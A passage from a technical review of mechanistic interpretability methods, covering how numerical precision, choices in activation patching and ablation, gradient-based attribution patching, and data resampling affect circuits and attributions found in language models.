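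Low precision can also damage the model under study. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that running the small language model Pythia-70M in bf16 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Rounding only the weights to bf16 and calculating in fp32 gave a loss of 4.56. The model's logits are near 1,000, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 or 8 apart, so rounding gives the same logit to many tokens that should have different ones. Centring the unembedding would probably reduce this damage by bringing the logits closer to zero.

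### Telling noise from a bug

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the differences that its developers normally see between the new loader's output and Hugging Face's in a single run of the model:

| Setting | Normal maximum difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, standard attention code | 0.00005 (0.0001 or more is suspicious) |
| fp32, PyTorch's faster attention code | 0.0005 |
| bf16, standard attention code | 0.01 |

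These thresholds come from experience with one library. A bug, such as the wrong small constant in a normalisation formula, can still produce a difference below them.

The developers therefore recommend running both programs again in float64, the same check that separates rounding error from a missing layer in DeepLIFT. A difference caused by a bug, such as a wrong constant, stays about the same size. Rounding error shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, because the gaps between float64 numbers are about 500 million times smaller than those between fp32 numbers. For example, a rounding difference of 0.0003 in fp32 should fall to roughly 10⁻¹².

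An unintended difference in settings, such as the date in the prompt, would also cause a discrepancy that remains in float64. If the test points to a bug, the developers suggest turning off weight processing, finding the first layer where the programs' outputs differ, and then turning the processing steps back on one at a time. Even if the test points to rounding, the rounding may still have affected the conclusion, because a conclusion can depend on a very small difference.

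### When small errors grow

The best-documented case is a near-tie between two possible next words. Yuan and colleagues found that, at one point in a response, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The model picked a different word in each run, and everything it wrote afterwards could differ. They also ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in bf16, or about three of the 30 questions, and zero in fp32.

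Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors, as it did for DeepLIFT on networks with tanh. Activation patching can have the same problem when analysts divide the restored effect by the difference between the original and damaged runs. An error of 0.01 in the restored effect changes the score by 0.0025 if that difference is 4, but by 0.2 if it is 0.05. When analysts use a ranking cut-off to choose a circuit's components, a tiny change in a score can add or remove a component.

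In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks. If two blocks have nearly equal router scores, a rounding error can send the token to a different one. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that Mixtral, one such model, has logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. It suggests either skipping weight processing or using higher precision. For direct logit attribution, higher precision is better because the analysis needs the folded scales.

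Whether two values are exactly equal can also depend on numerical precision. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. In bf16, the gap between two candidate answers sometimes stayed exactly the same from one pass to the next, which made the model appear to have settled. These plateaus disappeared when the study calculated only the final step in fp32, leaving the bf16 activations unchanged. The broader finding about how predictions move between passes held, though the size of the effect varied by model.

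### Measured effects on probes, circuits and attributions

Few studies measure how numerical precision affects an explanation, and a model's accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and text messages, then applied them to activations from runs with other batch sizes and numerical formats. For activations at the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed.

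At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Where the two runs had generated the same tokens, 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the text had diverged, so the changes came mostly from differences in the text rather than from instability in the probes. Both tasks were fairly easy, and Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because more of their cases lie close to the decision boundary.

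*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits that patches a model's connections one at a time and discards those with little effect. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2, ACDC's area under the ROC curve was 0.98 in fp32 but 0.53 with all weights and activations in an 8-bit format. A score of 1 means that it separated the circuit's connections perfectly from the rest, and 0.5 is chance. The paper gives the 8-bit format's smallest step as about 0.016, while some of ACDC's cut-offs were as low as 0.001, so effects above the cut-off could be lost. Small effects also disappeared when the model added them to larger numbers.

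Keeping only the attention head under test in fp32 restored the score to 0.96, even though the other heads used 8 bits and the rest of the model used bf16. In a separate test with 4 bits instead of 8, the score was 0.61. Most interpretability work uses at least 16 bits, so the collapse at 8 bits does not show that ordinary bf16 is unsafe for patching.

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared attributions before and after rounding the weights of five image classifiers from fp32 to 8-bit integers. The attributions came from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from gradients in the last convolutional layer, and LIME, which randomly alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the results. The table shows the average correlation with the fp32 attributions.

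| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

EfficientNet-B0 remained competitive in accuracy after quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, so an analyst who checked only its predictions would have missed the change in its attributions. However, quantisation creates a slightly different model, and some of the new attributions may describe that model correctly. Quantisation is therefore a different problem from rounding during a calculation with fixed weights.

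*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also found that the effect of quantisation depends on the measure. Quantising language models to 4 or 8 bits hardly changed the number of neurons that never activate, but the number of neurons that an attribution method marked as important rose in smaller models and fell in larger ones. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantisation made attributions less faithful, but those attributions were lists of important words that the models wrote when asked, not scores calculated from their activations.

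None of these studies compares fp32 with bf16 for integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or activation patching on a language model with fixed weights. The closest evidence for gradient-based attribution is the stark difference between GPU and CPU maps from guided integrated gradients. Singhi and Kumari followed this up by compressing the input images, and guided integrated gradients was again less stable than plain integrated gradients. But compression changes the input, not the arithmetic, so the test does not show whether rounding caused the difference between the processors.

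## Activation patching: experiments that change the replacement

Two analysts who load identical weights and calculate in fp32 can still get different results from activation patching, because the name doesn't specify what replaces what. The three runs in the Eiffel Tower example are called the clean run (original prompt), the corrupted run (altered prompt) and the patched run (altered prompt with one activation restored). If LD is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers ("Paris" minus "Rome"), Zhang and Nanda calculate the effect as

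effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference.

Other researchers patch in the opposite direction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines activation patching as copying corrupted activations into the clean run. This is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for analysing reward models, which score other models' responses. In its documentation, an effect of 1 means complete loss of the model's preference, whereas in the formula above it means complete restoration. *PatchBench* (2026) uses "activation patching" more loosely, for methods such as AlphaSteer that alter activations to correct a model's failures.

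Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define a patching experiment. The seven earlier papers they reviewed each used a different combination of these choices. The table shows two of these combinations, one from Meng and colleagues' factual-recall study and one from Kevin Wang and colleagues' test of their indirect-object circuit.

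| Choice | Options | Factual recall (2022) | Indirect object (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of component | Layer, attention head, neuron | Layer | Attention head |
| Part replaced | Whole output (node), one connection (edge), a path from input to output | Node | Node |
| Replacement | Zero, mean, noise, value from another run | Value from the clean run | Mean |
| Token positions | All or selected | Selected | Selected |
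| Direction | Corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Restore | Corrupt |
| Set | The components under study or everything else | The components under study | Everything else |

The analyst must also choose an output metric, such as a probability or a logit difference.

### What a replacement removes

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from another prompt. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers depend on that value. Zero ablation changes it to 0, and the model fails. Mean and resample ablation both replace it with 5, so nothing changes. An analyst using zero ablation would call the component essential, while an analyst using either of the other methods would call it irrelevant.

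Miller and colleagues found a real case of this in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a model's weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. The program calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper that introduced ACDC, counted this connection as part of the correct circuit because zero-ablating it breaks the program. But the paper's three search algorithms used or approximated resample ablation and did not fully recover the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match resample ablation and adapted two of the algorithms to search for connections instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

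When the replacement comes from another prompt, patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions with two kinds of altered prompt, one that changes the letter of the correct answer and one that changes its content.

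The choice of replacement can determine which components an analyst finds. One indirect-object prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small's circuit for it includes heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer attention away from that name, and three "name movers" that copy the remaining name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching missed most of the name movers, but almost every technique they tried found all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead.

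### When either component is enough

Suppose components A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An OR circuit outputs 1 if either component is 1, while an AND circuit outputs 1 only if both are.

| Circuit | Clean run | Clean run with A corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, corrupting A has no effect because B alone is enough, but restoring A has the full effect. In the AND circuit, corrupting A has the full effect, but restoring it has none because B is still missing. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that the two directions are not symmetric. Corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

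Real models contain rough versions of OR circuits. If an analyst ablates a name mover head in GPT-2 small, a previously inactive backup head starts doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating the original component would then show only about 30% of its true effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections in GPT-2 small by which direction of patching detected them. They labelled a connection AND if only corruption detected it, OR if only restoration did, and additive if both did. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output, but this nearly follows from the definition of the label. More informatively, the inputs to each OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as backups would, while AND gates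 usually combined components with different functions.

They also compared circuits of equal size found by corruption alone and by both directions. Removing the circuits found by both directions did more damage to the model, which suggests that they included more of the backups. But the two kinds reproduced the model's output about equally well when run on their own, so that test alone would not reveal the missing backups.

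The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept almost 70% of its accuracy when all heads outside a comparison set were set to zero. Zeroing only the comparison set lowered accuracy by less than 6%. An analyst who ran only the first test might conclude that the comparison heads were important.

### Noise, metrics and groups of layers

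Zhang and Nanda (2023) also changed the metric in the factual-recall experiment and compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With noise, the last token had 1.74 times as much effect as the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as much when measured by logit difference, so changing the metric reversed which position looked more important. With swapped names, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token looked more important on both metrics.

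Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. The indirect-object circuit has two "negative name movers", which lower the correct name's logit. In the corrupted run with a swapped name, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the negative heads lowered it by 0.022, less than the study's cut-off for detecting a head. The study detected both heads when it used logit difference, which has no such floor.

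Meng and colleagues had restored several neighbouring layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored five layers together, the peak was 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, around layer 15. So part of the apparent concentration came from the layers acting jointly, and the result for a group does not show what any one of its layers does.

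Zhang and Nanda's evidence against noise comes from the name movers. On clean prompts, these heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally direct the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only 49% of it after noise, so noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the name. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that too little noise is also a problem, because the model can still give the correct answer at a level just below the one Meng and colleagues used.

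### The 87% circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They calculated the means from prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues repeated the test with different settings.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
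|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, well over 100% |
| Use values from one other prompt instead of a mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the correct person second | Higher than with the other order |
| Average the percentages for separate prompts | Higher |

The first change matters most, because the original study described its circuit as a set of connections. In *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post about the paper, Miller and colleagues report a score of close to 150% for connections. A score above 100% means the circuit on its own favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, so a score near 150% indicates a worse match for the model than 87% does.

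Testing a circuit by keeping whole heads intact also keeps connections that aren't in the circuit. If a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to C, keeping A's whole output lets it influence both. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a copying task in five Pythia language models. Keeping every outgoing connection from the circuits' components, rather than only the selected ones, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

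A software defect may also have affected the 87%. Miller and colleagues reproduced that figure with a mean over only about four prompts. They point out that the circuit's public code divides the requested number of prompts among all the sentence templates, so each mean uses far fewer than the user requested. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with different code, but Miller and colleagues think it probably had the same defect. They suggest that a mean over so few prompts still contains some information about particular names and pushes the model towards wrong answers.

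The result also depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and these percentages average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages. Miller and colleagues consider the average of the percentages more natural, but it is less stable, because a prompt's percentage becomes very large when the full model's difference is near zero, and some prompts scored over 10,000%.

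Even so, the individual scores show that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. The 87% hides these mismatches, and rare failures are even harder to see in an average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether the same circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes, which occurred on only 225 of 26,000 held-out prompts.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation outside the circuit, the model often gave the right sport, but with resample ablation its accuracy was 0%. Mean-ablating the entire model reduces its accuracy to chance, 33%, whereas values from a prompt about another athlete push it towards that athlete's sport. The study that found the circuit was meant to locate where the model recalls the sport. Its conclusion held despite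 the 0% accuracy, because ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both replacements.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that activation patching needs another model run for every measurement. The models Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 attention heads and feed-forward blocks but at least 229,376 neurons, so patching each neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt.

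Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activation a, the estimated effect of restoring it is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) × (gradient of the metric with respect to a)

The analyst takes the gradient in the corrupted run, and one backward pass computes it for every component. To estimate the effect of corrupting a component, the analyst reverses the subtraction and takes the gradient in the clean run.

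The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly with the activation. It fails for the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against plain gradients, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, the estimated effect of corruption is zero, because the function is flat at 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of restoration is 2. The true change is 1 in both directions.

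OR circuits, in which either of two connections A and B is enough, cause another failure. ACDC tests connections in turn, so it can remove A, which has no effect while B is intact, and then keep B because removing it too would change the output. Attribution patching scores each connection while the other is intact, so both get zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that attribution patching misses every OR connection when it estimates the effect of corruption, and every AND connection when it estimates the effect of restoration.

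EAP-IG, a later version, averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as integrated gradients does. Suppose the OR circuit computes A + B − AB and the AND circuit computes AB. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the average gradient is 0.5 for each component in both circuits. EAP-IG would therefore find both components but could not distinguish an OR from an AND. Another version, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods add another choice to activation patching, the steps for EAP-IG and the propagation rule for relevance patching.

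Li and Subramani compared the two methods on six tasks in five models, using 1,000 prompts per task. The rank correlation between the methods' scores for the same prompt averaged only 0.36. They built circuits from the components that often ranked in the top 10%. Changing the approximation altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

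### Replacements designed to do less damage

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing an activation can harm a model in two ways. The replacement deletes information the model needed, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, a value from another prompt might make the model act as if "Alice" had appeared in the sentence. To measure how much a component contributes, an analyst needs to isolate the effect of the deletion.

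Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's output for prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Zero ablation, mean ablation and ordinary resampling also remove all the component's information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing. On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation.

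They then ranked components by importance under each method. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation also makes published circuits look better. On the indirect-object task, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss under optimal ablation than the manually discovered one. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower than the manual circuit. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because researchers built the manual circuit from a detailed understanding of the model. But that argument depends on the manual circuit being largely right, which is part of what a circuit test should establish.

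The constant can still carry information that all the prompts share, such as that the answer is a name. Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, can therefore miss a component that always outputs a necessary 5. The term "optimal ablation" also covers two different calculations. Li and Janson choose the constant to match the full model's output, while *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, chooses it to predict the text in the task dataset and trains it for at most 1,000 steps. The two targets differ wherever the model is wrong.

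Li and Janson also repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, using an optimal constant in place of noise. When they restored attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt, the effect was 42.6%, whereas the peak with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average effect was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore showed more clearly where attention matters. This does not settle the dispute over the peak near layer 16, because that dispute concerned the feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject.

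Patching can produce an unnatural state even when the prompt is natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if the unusual state activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which could even produce the behaviour the analyst expected. For learned interventions, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty on unnatural states. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, though they describe the method as a first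 step.

### Conclusions that survived a change of method

Several recent studies repeated their main experiments with a different replacement. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. The standard deviations were about 6 points, so the two results are hard to tell apart. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

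Changing the replacement can change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that its attribution method linked most strongly to language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when the neurons' activations were replaced with those from an alternative input, and by 6.2 points when they were replaced with means. Accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point with either replacement. The claim that these neurons are specialised held in both cases, but the 19.6-point drop includes the effect of misleading the model as well as the loss of the neurons' contribution.

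These checks support broad claims, such as that a group of components matters more for one task than for others. They provide less support for claims about exactly which components belong to a circuit or what percentage of behaviour it explains, which is where Miller and colleagues found the largest changes.

### Different questions or poor reporting?

These procedures may not actually conflict. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if a question is stated clearly enough, one kind of ablation is correct for it. Miller and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that the ablation partly determines the task.

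The reply works well for the toy examples. Whether a component is necessary is a separate question from whether it is sufficient, and whether the model needs a constant is separate from whether it needs information that varies.

Miller and colleagues conceded that they had described mean ablation imprecisely. They had written that it isolates the indirect-object task from the more general decision to output a name. The commenter pointed out that this depends on the prompts used to compute the mean, since an average over ordinary web text would behave more like zero ablation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that avoids part of this problem by fixing the altered prompt for every input. This makes entrants' scores comparable, but anyone using a circuit as evidence still has to check that the fixed prompts suit the claim.

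The reply also leaves several disagreements unexplained. A mean over four prompts is a noisier estimate of the same quantity than a mean over 100 prompts. If the published claim is about the connections in a circuit, a test of whole heads does not answer a different question about that circuit. EAP-IG and relevance patching both approximate the same patching effect, so when their scores barely agree, at least one is a poor estimate. A full description of both methods would not show which, but an analyst could find out by patching the disputed components directly.

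## Circuits discovered again from new data

The same discovery method can produce a different circuit when run on another batch of prompts from the same task. If that happens, the first circuit may reflect the batch as much as the model.

### Score, average, cut off

Automated circuit discovery usually has three steps. The program scores every connection, or edge, in the model on every prompt, either by patching the edge or by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching it. It then averages each edge's scores over the prompts. Finally, it keeps the edges with the highest averages. ACDC tests edges one after another, but it also uses a cut-off to decide which to keep.

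A cut-off can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the circuit. For example, if four edges have nearly equal averages and the analyst keeps the top two, a slight change in those averages could replace both.

| Edge | Average, first batch | Average, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.103 (kept) | 0.100 |
| B | 0.101 (kept) | 0.098 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.101 (kept) |
| D | 0.097 | 0.102 (kept) |

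No average changed by more than 0.005, yet the two circuits share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0. If the averages had been 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, changes this small would not have altered the circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the scores vary in GPT-2 small. When they patched every edge on every prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often close to half its mean. In gradient estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

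Exact effects vary because an edge may matter more for some prompts than for others, not because of measurement error. Averaging over prompts also reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. For an edge with an average effect of 0.100, that is 0.005, as large as the biggest change in the table.

### How much the circuits change

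Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. For the bootstrap, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, so each repeated some prompts and left out others. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from a related distribution. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

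| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts surprisingly changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But the two experiments probably differed in more than how the prompts were varied. On indirect-object identification in the base Llama model, the bootstrap circuits had an error of 66% and the paraphrase circuits 16%. Resampling did not cause the higher error, because a circuit found with the same method in a separate comparison had an error of 65%.

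The averages also cover a wide range. Under the bootstrap, the Jaccard index for indirect-object identification was 0.67 in GPT-2 small but only 0.39 and 0.34 in the two Llama models. It was 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but the circuit for that task apparently had only one edge.

Changing the estimator or averaging method sometimes produced a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was below 0.1. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one gradient estimator produced a nine-edge circuit for indirect-object identification that shared only one edge with the six-edge reference circuit, an overlap of 0.07. The nine-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts.

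Several of the circuits in these comparisons have fewer than 15 edges, so a difference of one edge can change the Jaccard index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score only 0.75. A difference in size also lowers the index. In the base Llama model, a 448-edge circuit and a seven-edge circuit had an index of 0.016, which is the highest value possible for those sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one.

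A circuit with an error of 69% does not explain the model's behaviour, so its instability is weak evidence about circuits that do. Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small is a fairer test because its circuit, which had 20 edges, had an error of 11%. The bootstrap overlap was 0.67, still below the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose.

The circuits still overlapped far more than random ones would. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the greater-than task, 330 circuits together used only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

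Stability also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each prompt and measured what share of its units appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. But the stable circuits were not task-specific. Removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. A circuit made of large components can therefore be stable and still reveal little about how the model does a particular task.

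### New batches, new wording and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when the analyst draws a new batch of prompts. Rephrasing variance is the change when the analyst rewords the prompts. Sample-wise variance is the difference, which can be large, in how well a circuit matches the model from one prompt to the next.

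Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), reduces resampling variance. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step equal weight, which can misjudge an activation that changes unevenly along the path. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step:

EAP-IG score = (total change in a) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ (gradient at each step × change in a during that step)

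Suppose the input x rises from 0 to 1, and two activations are a₁ = x² and a₂ = x. If the metric is a₁² + 0.8a₂, corrupting a₁ lowers it by 1 and corrupting a₂ lowers it by 0.8. With many small steps, CEAP gives scores of 1 and 0.8, while EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8. EAP-IG ranks the activations in the wrong order because a₁ changes most near the end of the path, where the metric's gradient with respect to a₁ is highest.

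Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scores are always in the right order when the metric is a sum of separate functions, one for each activation, but that EAP-IG's scores may not be. The proof does not cover activations that interact. In the OR circuit A + B − AB, where A and B interact, CEAP and EAP-IG both give each component a score of 0.5.

CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four batches of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000 for each task. CEAP's circuits overlapped across batches at least as much as EAP-IG's. The two methods' circuits matched the full model about equally well, so CEAP did not gain stability by selecting irrelevant edges.

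With CEAP, circuits still vary when a prompt is rephrased. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but almost not at all between groups. Templates also affected the circuits on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every phrasing.

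This can be true even though Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing. They averaged scores over whole datasets, and an average can be stable without describing any single prompt. If the model uses edge A on half the prompts and edge B on the other half, both edges will get a moderate average score in every large batch.

Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance largely benign. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on a prompt as

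U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is the change in the metric from the corrupted input to the clean one. Like the single-prompt percentages that Miller and colleagues calculated, U becomes very large when the model's own value is close to zero, and most of the extreme values in the experiments came from such prompts. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.06 for the circuit, U is 5. If Q is 0.8 and 0.6, U is only 0.25, although the difference is four times as large. Extreme values persisted even when each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause.

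This is a good reason not to compare U across prompts, but some small differences still matter. If the model barely prefers one answer, a difference of 0.05 can change which answer the circuit gives.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that the model uses different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must predict D. They drew the words from four bands based on how often they appear in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three batches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

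They then added the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition to the edges common to all five. If the extra edges carried out a computation specific to rare words, for example, they should have raised accuracy mainly on rare words. The last column of the table gives the average gain on the other conditions as a share of the gain on the condition in which the edges were selected.

| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain that transferred |
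|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from different batches of the same band, and most of the gain transferred. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet across the five models, circuits kept on average 99% to 102% of their accuracy on another batch from their own band.

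Whole circuits were not always interchangeable across frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the two bands of more common words scored 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

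A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on feed-forward blocks. The same discovery procedure found circuits with an average overlap of 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

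A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the gain transferring between bands. These findings may not extend to every search, since Mahale found circuits for one task that were functionally uncorrelated.

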